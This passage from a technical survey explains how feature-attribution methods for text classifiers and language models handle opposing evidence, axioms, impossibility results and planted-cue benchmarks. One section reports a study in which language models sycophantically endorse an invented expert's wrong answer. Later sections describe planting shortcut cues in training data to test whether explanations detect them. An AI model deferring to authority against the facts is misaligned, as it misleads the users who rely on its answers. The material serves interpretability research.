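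Yin and Neubig then used sentence pairs in which a grammatical rule decides between two words. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 such patterns, contrastive weights on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo generally matched the deciding word better than ordinary weights, which didn't always beat random scores. The gain tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. The test assumes the model uses the word the rule points to, so a mismatch could also mean the model found another cue.

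Their user study suggests a modest practical benefit. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and they were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The study left out the gradient norm, one of the three adapted methods, partly because it has no sign. The norm measures how sensitive the gap between the two words' scores is to a token, but it doesn't show which word the token favors.

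The user chooses the foil, and a language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of candidates. Yin and Neubig found that explanations for similar foils often rely on similar evidence. When the target was "he", for instance, female pronouns formed a cluster of foils with similar explanations. A few well-chosen foils may therefore be enough.

### Contrasting with all the other classes

When there is no obvious class to compare against, one can subtract an average over the alternatives. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract a feature's mean contribution to all classes, because shifting every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The mean for "court" is 4/3, so its weight for sports becomes −0.33. But this average counts weather and law equally, even though law is the more plausible alternative.

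A method that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022 weights each rival by how likely it is. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, restate it as

a_i(t) − Σ_s α_s · a_i(s), with α_s = exp(z_s) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

where t is the target class and both sums run over the other classes. With "court" in the article, law has an α of 0.98, and the weight of "court" for sports is 1 − 0.98 × 3, or about −1.9.

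This weighted contrast is closely related to explaining the probability, as the gradient of the log-probability shows:

∇ log P(t) = (1 − P(t)) · [∇z_t − Σ_s α_s · ∇z_s]

The bracketed term is the weighted contrast applied to gradients. The factor in front of it is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Neither does P(t), the extra common factor in the gradient of the probability itself. Most gradient-based methods therefore contrast the class with its likely alternatives when they explain the probability, but not when they explain the logit.

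Eriksson and colleagues tested the difference on a network that classifies birds, using images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions with positive weights, or only those with negative weights, and blurred the rest. The figures below are for GradCAM, a gradient-based method for images, and give the share of each class when only the top two count:

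| | Original image | Supporting regions kept | Opposing regions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, logit explained | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Top class, weighted contrast | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Second class, logit explained | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Second class, weighted contrast | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

When the explanation targeted the logit, keeping only the regions it marked as opposing the second class, and blurring the rest, raised that class's share from 0.29 to 0.40. Blurring may push both classes towards an even split, which could account for some of this rise, but the weighted contrast lowered the share to 0.20 under the same blurring. Its signs therefore better indicated which species the classifier would favor. However, the measure compares two classes, which favors a method designed to do the same. In another experiment, which altered pixels according to gradients, each explanation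 did best on the quantity it explained. The weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy, while the ordinary explanation raised the logit.

Subtracting the plain mean gave almost the same result as the ordinary explanation for the bird images, because there were so many species that each rival had only a small share in the mean.

### Logit, log-probability or probability

The usual objection to explaining probabilities is that they barely change once the logit is large. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a probability computed from the logit x_1 + x_2, with both inputs at 0 in the baseline. If x_1 is 50 and x_2 is 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1 and x_1 gets a weight of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but each input gets a weight of 0.25. The weight of x_1 halves although its contribution to the logit has doubled. This makes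 weights for probabilities hard to compare between texts, which is a good reason to explain the logit or a difference between logits when combining many explanations.

The choice can also reorder the tokens within a single text. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, asked the language model OLMoE 120 factual questions and applied Integrated Gradients to the tokens of its answers. The explained token, prompt and baseline stayed the same, and only the output score changed:

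| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

On average, only two or three of the top five prompt tokens stayed in the top five. The softmax example would lead us to expect the logit to disagree with the other scores, because the logit ignores competing tokens. The log-probability and the probability disagree most, which is more surprising because one always rises when the other does. At any single point, their gradients differ only by the factor P(t), so they rank the tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path along which P(t) changes, so points where the answer token is very unlikely count fully for the log-probability and hardly at all for the probability.

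If this explanation is right, the effect depends on the method. Leave-one-out gives the same ranking for log-probability and probability, because whichever removal leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-probability. Numerical error may also have contributed to Nguyen's figures, because OLMoE sends each token through a few of many subnetworks and the selection can switch abruptly along the path. In a test on 60 of the questions, the weights differed from the actual change in the logit by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps. The correlations therefore probably overstate how much the choice of score matters for a conventional classifier.

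### Cancellation inside a method

So far the positive and negative weights have been visible, and the analyst could decide how to combine them. Opposing effects can also cancel before the method returns a weight. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with the function

f = (x_1 − x_2)²

at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. We can read it as a grammar checker that adds 1 to its "error" logit if a sentence contains "either" without "or", or "or" without "either". A sentence with both words scores 0, and so does the empty text. Along the straight path between them the two inputs are always equal, so the gradient is zero everywhere and Integrated Gradients gives both words a weight of 0. Yet removing either word would raise the error score by 1. Sorting by magnitude doesn't help, because there is no magnitude left to sort by.

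Shapley values have the same problem as Integrated Gradients. Whichever word comes first adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, so both average 0. Any complete method that treats interchangeable inputs alike must give this answer, because the two weights must be equal and sum to 0. Leave-one-out gives each word −1, which shows their influence, but its weights don't satisfy completeness. A table of pairs would also show their influence, with +1 for each word and −2 for the two together.

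Cai and colleagues suspect that cancellation partly explains why Integrated Gradients performed no better than random on an image transformer, though they also consider saturation a possible cause. They suggest averaging over several paths. A version that added noise to the points on the path did better on that network, but it can't solve their own example, because a path that adds "either" first gives weights of +1 and −1, its mirror image gives −1 and +1, and the signed average is again 0. Avoiding this would require taking magnitudes before averaging. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar loss in image explanations, where signed averaging cancelled the weights of pixels outside the main object even though deleting such pixels changed the output.

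RevealCancel, the DeepLIFT rule mentioned earlier, targets cancellation at individual units of a network. Take the smaller of x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 3, which a network can compute as

min(x_1, x_2) = x_2 − max(0, x_2 − x_1)

The unit max(0, ·) receives +3 from x_2 and −1 from x_1 and outputs 2. The Rescale rule passes both through at full value, so x_2 gets 3 − 3 = 0 and x_1 gets all the credit for the output of 1. RevealCancel instead asks how much the positive and negative inputs each change the unit's output, averaged over the two orders of adding them:

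- The +3 changes the output by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes after the −1, so it gets 2.5.
- The −1 changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes after the +3, so it gets −0.5.

Now x_2 gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x_1 gets 0.5, which matches the Shapley values. The rule is in effect a small Shapley calculation at each unit, with the positive inputs as one player and the negative inputs as the other. So it doesn't help with the grammar checker, where the Shapley values are zero.

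RevealCancel can also give weight to noise. Suppose a unit responds only when its input exceeds 2, and it receives +3 and −2. The total is 1, so the unit stays at 0. Rescale gives both inputs 0, but RevealCancel gives them +0.5 and −0.5, because the +3 alone would have activated the unit. These scores are useful if the −2 is real opposing evidence, but misleading if both inputs are noise. In an experiment on simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results by using Rescale in the early layers, which detect patterns, and RevealCancel only in the later layer that combines them.

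### Whether to drop negative weights

Some researchers avoid the difficulties of opposing evidence by discarding it. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, give an unusually detailed defense of this choice. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user or an authority even when the claim is wrong. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question, a short biography of an invented expert and the expert's endorsement of a wrong answer. Five models with 8 billion parameters gave 25,650 responses, and Integrated Gradients explained the logit of the chosen answer. The authority's share of the evidence was

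share = P_authority / (P_authority + P_question)

where P is the sum of the positive token weights in that part of the prompt. The share was higher when the model followed the expert than when it gave the correct answer in 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, and the difference was statistically significant in 24.

About half of the 2.44 million token weights were negative. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the largest of these and found mostly punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". No words about the expert's credentials or the subject of the question appeared among the top 25 for any model. They also tried calculating the share from signed sums, but the result was unstable and produced significant differences in 31 of 75 comparisons, compared with 57 of 75 when they used only positive weights.

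The finding about punctuation doesn't seem to justify dropping only the negative weights, because the positive ones appear no different. In one of the study's examples, the three largest positive weights fell on the opening "The", a full stop and a comma. If weights on such tokens are noise, they will be positive about as often as negative, and keeping only the positive ones prevents them from cancelling. A block of 100 tokens with random weights (standard deviation 0.1) would collect about 4 points of "support" this way. The comparison between responses may still be valid, because the prompts in both groups had similar blocks. But a share of 0.5 doesn't show that the expert and the question had equal influence.

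*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) handles the same noise by excluding punctuation and formatting tokens, whatever their sign. This treats positive and negative weights more equally, but it would hide a classifier's reliance on exclamation marks. Excluding function words as well would have hidden the articles that determined the label in the beer-review experiment.

The net share is unstable because it divides by the total net contribution, which can be close to zero. Suppose the authority text has weights of +3.0 and −2.9 and the question text has +0.50 and −0.55. The net contributions are 0.10 and −0.05, so the authority text's net share is 0.10/0.05, or 200%. If the −0.55 were −0.59, the share would rise to 1,000%, but the difference between the two net contributions would only grow from 0.15 to 0.19. An analyst could keep the negative weights and avoid the unstable ratio by reporting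 that difference or by listing support and opposition separately. The larger number of significant results doesn't show which measure is more accurate, since a measure can separate two groups of responses well without accurately describing what drove them.

Elsewhere, negative weights clearly carry information. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) gave a weight to every pair of tokens to explain a model that scores how similar two sentences are. At one late layer, 38% of the weights were negative, and in one example the word "poorly", which reversed the meaning of its sentence, correctly counted against similarity. The 5% of token pairs with the largest magnitudes added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. For many sentence pairs, the strongest weights alone were a poor summary of the total because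 weaker weights offset them.

*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) examines models that answer questions about videos. Masking all the features with negative Shapley values raised accuracy in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 14 percentage points, and lowered it in two. Many of those features were apparently real distractors. The masking procedure treated the correct answer differently from the wrong ones, so the gains don't show how much accuracy would improve in ordinary use.

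In the sycophancy study, the loss of negative weights matters most for the responses that resisted the expert. In those responses, the explained logit belongs to the correct answer and the expert's claim supports a different one, so the claim's influence should appear largely as negative weights. If the claim has a net weight of −3 in one response and 0 in another, with no positive weights in either, it adds nothing to the authority's share in either case. The measure therefore can't distinguish a model that ignored the expert from one that was swayed but still chose the correct answer. Explaining the logit of the claimed answer minus that of the correct answer would separate the two cases. A positive weight would then favor the expert, whichever answer the model gave.

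## What mathematics guarantees and rules out

The toy classifier's formula does not determine how to divide the 3-point bonus for "not bad" between the two words. Theorists therefore list axioms, properties any acceptable division should have, and work out which methods satisfy them.

### What the axioms determine

Let v(S) be the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are present, minus its output for the baseline. Shapley's theorem of 1953, which Sarpong and Commey restate, uses four axioms:

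- Completeness: the weights add up to v for the full text.
- Symmetry: two words with the same effect in every context get the same weight.
- Dummy: a word that never changes v gets a weight of zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two functions, each word's weight is the sum of its weights for those functions.

Only Shapley values satisfy all four axioms, and the toy classifier shows why. Its logit is the sum of 2·fun, −2·bad and 3·(not·bad), so linearity lets us divide each term among the words separately. In the first term, "not" and "bad" have no effect, so "fun" gets 2. In the second, only "bad" has an effect, so it gets −2. In the third, "not" and "bad" are interchangeable, so each gets 1.5. The totals are again 1.5 for "not", −0.5 for "bad" and 2 for "fun". The general proof works the same way, because any function of present and absent words is a sum of such products. A different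 derivation, using Lundberg and Lee's consistency axiom, gives the same weights.

Dropping an axiom allows other values. The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, averages a word's effect over all sets of the other words, counting each set equally. It satisfies every axiom except completeness. If three words add 1 point to the score only when all are present, each gets a weight of a quarter, so the weights sum to three quarters of a point instead of 1.

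The symmetry axiom splits the bonus for "not bad" equally between the two words. The axiom is more a convention of fairness than a fact about the classifier, and a linguist might prefer to credit the whole bonus to "not", since it modifies "bad".

All four axioms also assume that v has already been chosen. If we use the text "not" as the baseline instead of the empty text, "not" gets 0, "bad" gets +1 and "fun" gets 2. These weights also satisfy the axioms, but "bad" has changed sign. For the same reason, the dummy axiom doesn't guarantee a weight of zero for a feature the model never uses. Body mass index was such a feature in the mortality model mentioned earlier, but realistic replacements let it change v, so the axiom did not require its weight to be zero.

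Sarpong and Commey identify five choices that an attribution method makes, often without stating them:

| Choice | Question it answers | Example for text |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a word to be absent? | Deletion, a mask token or a plausible replacement |
| Reference | What do we compare the text with? | An empty or an average review |
| Path | How do we get from the reference to the text? | The straight line in Integrated Gradients |
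| Perturbation distribution | Which altered texts count as nearby? | LIME's random deletions and its kernel |
| Conservation rule | What passes back through the network, and how does it divide? | The ε-rule in relevance propagation |

The axioms don't determine any of these choices. For instance, replacing features with fixed values and replacing them with realistic ones are guaranteed to give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, and the words of a sentence are not. The uniqueness results for Integrated Gradients also apply only within a class of methods chosen in advance.

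Choosing the more faithful explanation requires first choosing a criterion, because formal criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). In the toy classifier, for example, leave-one-out exactly predicts the effect of deleting any single word, whereas the Shapley values are off by 1.5 for both "not" and "bad". When all three words are deleted together, the Shapley values are exact and leave-one-out is off by 3.

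### Weights and what-if questions

Inferring from a positive weight that more of the feature would raise the score, as many users do, can be no better than guessing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for any method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. They assume only a weak form of linearity: if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's weight depends only on its own function.

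Suppose three classifiers look only at the length of a review. The review has 500 words, and the baseline is a length of zero.

| Classifier | Logit at 0 words | Logit at 500 words | Weight of length | Effect of 100 more words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | +0.4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | +0.4 |

Classifier A's logit rises steadily with review length. B's rises to 3 at 300 words and then declines. C behaves like A between 400 and 600 words but differs for very short reviews. When there is only one feature, completeness requires its weight to equal the classifier's output for the review minus its output for the baseline. A and B therefore get the same weight, even though extra words between 400 and 600 raise A's logit and lower B's. C gets a different weight from A despite responding to length in the same way over that range.

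The proof generalizes this construction. Choose any behavior near the input and any weight, and then bend the function far from the input until the baseline output produces that weight. This requires two assumptions. The feature must have a range of possible values around its present one, with part of the baseline outside the neighborhood in question. The class of models must also be rich enough to contain the bent functions, which is true of ordinary neural networks but not of linear models. Any test that uses only the weights to tell two local behaviors apart, such as rising and falling, then satisfies

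sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the test's probability of recognizing the first behavior, and specificity is its probability of recognizing the second, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on each, for a sum of 1. The theorem shows that satisfying the axioms does not help answer this kind of question. Sarpong and Commey's summary suggests that the theorem shows the axioms contradict each other, but Shapley values satisfy both.

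A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at how often the weight has the wrong sign across a family of models. One such family is a·x² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline that has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the slope is positive when a exceeds 0.5, but the weight is positive only when a exceeds 4. The sign is therefore wrong in 31% of draws. Their general result for such families is an error rate between 25% and 50%, but it seems to require a baseline centered near zero. With a baseline fixed at 0.8, which their stated condition allows, the sign is wrong in only about 2% of draws. The errors come from how the model behaves between the baseline and the input, so a baseline near the input causes fewer of them.

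In experiments on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output with close to chance accuracy. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text, and their theorem does not apply directly to words that are simply present or absent, because such features have no values in between. But a similar problem remains, because classifiers that behave differently can have the same weights. An additive classifier that computes 1.5·not − 0.5·bad + 2·fun has the same Shapley weights for "not bad, fun" as the toy classifier. Deleting "bad" raises the additive classifier's logit by 0.5 but lowers the toy classifier's by 1, so a reader who sees only the weights cannot tell whether the deletion will raise or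 lower the logit.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question and then querying the model directly. To test whether a feature matters near an input, the user samples altered inputs at random and concludes that it does if any of them changes the output by more than a chosen amount. This test never gives a false positive, and it misses fewer real effects as the number of samples grows. In their example, ten features may each change by 5%, and the user wants to know whether the output can change by more than 1%. For models whose output cannot change faster than their input, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time.

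Questions about text often take far fewer runs to answer. It takes two runs to learn what deleting "bad" does, and 200 to check whether a classifier treats 200 surnames differently in the same sentence. But users often consult a ranking because they don't yet know which question to ask. A ranking can suggest hypotheses, which direct queries can then confirm or reject.

### Words that always occur together

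Another impossibility result concerns ranking features for a model as a whole. In contracts, the near-synonyms "null" and "void" almost always appear together. Suppose a classifier learns that the pair adds 2 to the logit for "termination clause". The training data then determine the sum of the two coefficients but hardly constrain how it is divided between them. One training run might assign 1.5 to "null" and 0.5 to "void", and another the reverse, with the same accuracy.

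Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have three properties at once. It cannot be faithful to every trained model, stable across training runs, and decisive about every pair. (They call the last property "complete", which has nothing to do with weights that add up.) The proof takes a few lines:

1. Some training run gives "null" more importance, and another gives "void" more.
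2. A decisive ranking must put one of them first, say "null".
3. A stable ranking keeps "null" first for every run.
4. The ranking is then unfaithful to the run in which "void" was more important.

The first line is the most important. It is known as the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Caraker and colleagues argue that the property holds whenever training is random and treats the correlated features alike. It does not hold for logistic regression with a squared penalty on its coefficients, which has a single solution. If the two words occur in exactly the same clauses, each gets a coefficient of 1, so they tie in every run. A fine-tuned BERT starts from different embeddings for "null" and "void", so the two orders may not be equally likely, but the contradiction requires only one run that produces each order.

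Near-synonyms don't always create this problem. If reviewers write either "dreadful" or "awful" but seldom both, the words rarely share a text and the data can determine both coefficients.

The way out is to give up decisiveness and allow ties. Caraker and colleagues' procedure, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds and averages each feature's global importance over them. If "null" and "void" are interchangeable, their averages converge and they should be reported as tied. In simulations with groups of correlated features, two single models ordered a pair of features differently 16% to 19% of the time, while two averages over 25 models did so 3% to 4% of the time. Two single models would order fully interchangeable features differently half the time, so the simulated data probably favored one feature slightly in many of the pairs.

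For pairs with a real difference, the number of models needed to keep the flip rate at 5% is

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference in importance and σ its standard deviation across runs. If Δ is a fifth of σ, this comes to 68 models, which is practical for small classifiers but expensive for large ones.

The theorem does not limit explanations of a single, fixed classifier. If the deployed model has coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5, a ranking with "null" first is faithful to it. Retraining changes the ranking because it changes the model. An average over 25 models describes what the training procedure tends to learn, which may not be what the deployed model learned. The average is better for claims about the data or the task, such as which terms mark a termination clause, while the deployed model's own weights are better for finding out why it flagged a particular contract.

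### Large weights on irrelevant features

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

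One of their examples has four features, which we can read as words. The classifier outputs 1 if word 4 is present together with exactly two of words 1, 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for a text with all four words. Words 1, 2 and 3 are enough to guarantee that output, and no minimal sufficient set contains word 4, so word 4 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, while the relevant words get −0.12 each, so a ranking by magnitude puts the only irrelevant word first.

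These figures use a value function that averages over all combinations of the absent words, each equally likely. Using the empty text as the baseline doesn't help, as it gives 0.25 for word 4 and −0.08 for each of the others. Both calculations correctly show that word 4 raises the output on average as words are added in random order, but it makes no difference once the other three are all present. Leave-one-out gives word 4 a weight of 0 here and the others −1 each, in line with the logical definition. But it would fail where either "great" or "superb" suffices, because it gives both words 0 although both are relevant.

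Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any larger number of features, some classifiers give an irrelevant feature a nonzero value, but their proof gives little information about how common these classifiers are. For n yes-or-no features there are 2^(2^n) possible classifiers. The proof guarantees roughly the square root of that number, or about 256 out of 65,536 for four features. The true number could be far higher, and trained text classifiers are in any case not a random sample of all possible classifiers.

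*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem entirely to the value functions (which it calls characteristic functions) and proposes new ones that remove some or all of the defects. To see how a different value function can help, suppose v(S) is 1 if the words in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant word never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so the dummy axiom gives it a weight of zero. In the example, word 4 gets 0 and the other three words get a third each.

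This repair supports the view that Shapley's formula isn't at fault, but it changes what the weights mean. They can no longer be negative, so they don't show which words counted against the prediction. Computing them also requires a guarantee that covers every possible combination of the other words, which is hard to get for a network like BERT. If the other words could be anything in the vocabulary, perhaps no small set of words would be sufficient. For most text classifiers, the practical lesson is only that a large Shapley value doesn't show that the prediction needed the word.

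### What LIME recovers from simple text classifiers

The results so far apply to any kind of data, but Mardaoui and Garreau analyzed LIME's text version, without its word-selection step. As the number of altered copies grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values that depend on the classifier, the text and the kernel. These values are linear in the classifier, so the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. The explanation of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, is therefore the average of its trees' explanations.

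For a classifier that only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also considered a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". For a long text and a very wide kernel, their formulas give coefficients of about 0.7 for "food", 0.2 each for "about" and "everything", and nearly zero for the rest. The Shapley values are 0.67 for "food" and 0.17 for each of the other two, so both methods rank the words in the same order and give them similar weights.

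For linear models they assumed TF-IDF features, which count a word more if it is frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. LIME's coefficient is then about

1.36 × (model's coefficient) × (word's TF-IDF value)

The factor of 1.36 arises because the software rescales each text's feature vector to a length of 1, so deleting words increases the values of those that remain by about 22% on average. The factor is roughly the same for every word, so LIME overstates the contributions but ranks them correctly. This is reassuring for bag-of-words classifiers with many words of similar weight. Experiments with LIME's default settings closely matched the predictions.

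*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* extends the analysis to a classifier with a single attention layer and finds that both gradient and LIME explanations are more informative than attention weights. The analysis does not yet cover deeper networks such as BERT.

### Why transformers aren't additive

The linear model that LIME fits is additive, so each word changes its output by a fixed amount. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer cannot compute such a model across all texts, apart from trivial cases. For example, if texts contain only the word "perfect", repeated different numbers of times, an additive model that gives the word a weight of 1.5 must raise the logit by 1.5 with each copy. But attention averages vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. Each layer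 therefore passes the same vector to the next regardless of the number of copies, and the logit doesn't change.

The proof assumes that the network has no information about word positions. BERT has this information and a special marker at the start, so its output could in principle vary with the number of copies. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version) and GPT-2 on artificial texts labeled according to an additive rule. The networks' logits stayed almost constant however many times "perfect" was repeated. Small fully connected networks followed the rule well, although they too had hardly seen such texts in training.

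The theorem is less damaging to local explanations than it may appear. It concerns all possible texts, whereas a local explanation only has to fit shortened versions of one text, and an additive model may do that reasonably well. But averaging does suggest how the fit will fail. Leemann and colleagues' alternative, SLALOM, gives each token a value v_i and an importance s_i and computes the logit as

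Σ α_i · v_i, with α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Suppose "great" has a value of 3, "fine" has a value of 1, and both have the same importance. Each word alone produces a positive logit, but together they produce a logit of 2, so adding "fine" to "great" lowers the logit by 1. An additive model with those values would predict 4. To get a single ranking, Leemann and colleagues multiply v_i by exp(s_i), which still gives "fine" a positive score even though it lowers the logit here.

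When up to ten random tokens were removed from real reviews, SLALOM predicted the new logits with up to 70% less error than the closest competitor. But when tokens were deleted in ranked order, SHAP's ranking did as well as SLALOM's on average. An additive explanation can therefore rank words usefully even if its weights poorly predict how much the logit will change.

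## Experiments in which the influential features are known

To measure how often attribution methods fail for trained classifiers, researchers need classifiers whose influential features they already know, so that they can compare a ranking with those features. A proof that the methods can fail for some classifier doesn't establish that rate.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way when they introduced it in 2016. They trained logistic regression and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted both so that at most ten words could influence any one prediction. The coefficients or the branches of the tree show which words these are. LIME's lists of ten words contained, on average, more than 90% of these influential words for both classifiers and both kinds of review. A greedy method, which keeps removing the most influential word until the label changes, did much worse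 on the trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

The test was fairly easy. A list of ten has room for every influential word, so a high score doesn't show that LIME ranked them correctly or gave them the right signs. It also helped that Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 altered copies of each review, three times the software's default, and that the classifiers ignored word order.

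In another experiment, "Why Should I Trust You?" added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the texts of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. The paper then paired random forests that were equally accurate on the validation data but differed in accuracy by at least five percentage points on the test data. A simulated user who distrusted predictions based on the artificial words picked the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with the greedy method's. The experiment tested the choice between forests, not the ranking of the words, and did not measure how heavily each forest relied on each artificial word.

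### Planting a cue in the training data

Nobody can limit BERT to ten words, but one can plant a cue in its training data that gives away the label, as Zhou and colleagues did with the articles in the beer reviews. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned this idea into a protocol for comparing attribution methods:

1. Choose a kind of cue and invent tokens for it that don't occur in the original data.
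2. Copy some of the texts at random, insert the cue at random positions, and label each copy as the cue dictates. Add enough copies to enlarge the dataset by 20%.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another of the same type on the original.
4. Check that the first classifier relies on the cue.
5. Explain its predictions for texts that contain the cue, and see how high the cue ranks.

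They built three cues from two invented tokens, #0 and #1:

- **Single token:** #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1.
- **Token in context:** the same rule applies, but only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the class.

The two longer cues imitate a shortcut that classifiers learn from film reviews. When a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", these classifiers ignore most of the review. Neither the "3" nor the "10" alone is enough to identify the label.

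Step 4 consists of two checks. First, the classifier trained on the enlarged data has to label new texts containing the cue almost perfectly, which shows that it learned the cue. BERT and an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) both averaged 99.9% over nine combinations of cue and dataset. Second, the classifier trained on the original data has to do no better than chance on the same texts, which shows that nothing else in them predicts the label, and it got 50%. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so the classifiers trained on the enlarged data had also learned the original task.

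Neither check shows that a classifier uses both parts of a two-token cue, such as #0 and its context token. Bastings and colleagues put single cue tokens into some of the ordinary training texts, without changing the labels, to discourage the classifier from relying on #0 alone. But the test texts contain either the complete cue or none of it, so a classifier that ignored the context token would still pass both checks. Testing the classifier on texts with only #0 would show whether it uses both tokens.

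### Which methods found the cue

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the cue's tokens that rank first for a one-token cue or in the top two for a two-token cue. The table gives the range over three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full reviews, and Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
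|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
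| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings. It is the simplest method in the table, and researchers had often dismissed it because it has no sign. Gradient times input always ranked a one-token cue first on the LSTM, but ranked the same cue first in only 29% to 59% of cases on BERT. A method may therefore work on one network and fail on another, or work with a single token and fail with two.

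A precision of 0.5 on a two-token cue often means that the method ranks one token first and misses the other. The L2 norm did roughly this on the LSTM. In the toxicity data, a reader would have had to go 13 to 26 places down the ranking, on average, to find both tokens.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's. That might explain why the L2 norm did well on BERT, but not why the mean of the same gradients did so badly. A likelier reason for the mean's poor result is that BERT normalizes each token's vector right after adding position information to the embedding. Normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the output. The 768 rates of change in the gradient must therefore sum to zero for every token in every text, which makes their mean zero too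 and leaves only rounding error to rank. If that error is largest where the gradient is largest and its sign is random, the planted token should land near the top about as often as near the bottom. This would fit the precision of about 0.4 and the cue's mean rank of 43 to 48 in the toxicity data.

Because normalization also removes a vector's overall scale, the products that gradient times input adds up for each token nearly cancel. The removal of scale would also explain why Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine settings. As the vectors shrink towards zero, their gradients grow but keep the same direction, so averaging the gradients along the path doesn't change the ranking.

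Other settings mattered too. Integrated Gradients on BERT scored as low as 0.14 with the padding token as its baseline. LIME did better with 1,000 copies than with 100, but 3,000 barely improved it further. It also usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, which BERT doesn't see while learning to classify. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, working at the same time, averaged their gradient scores and found one-token cues in only 12% to 13% of texts. Bastings and colleagues blame the averaging for this low rate. All the figures in the table come from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

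### Later tests on language models

BERT and LSTMs are now old and small. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead used GPT-2, which is also small but reads text from left to right, as today's large language models do. They also chose a more natural cue. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted the name of a "good" actor into positive reviews or a "bad" actor into negative ones.

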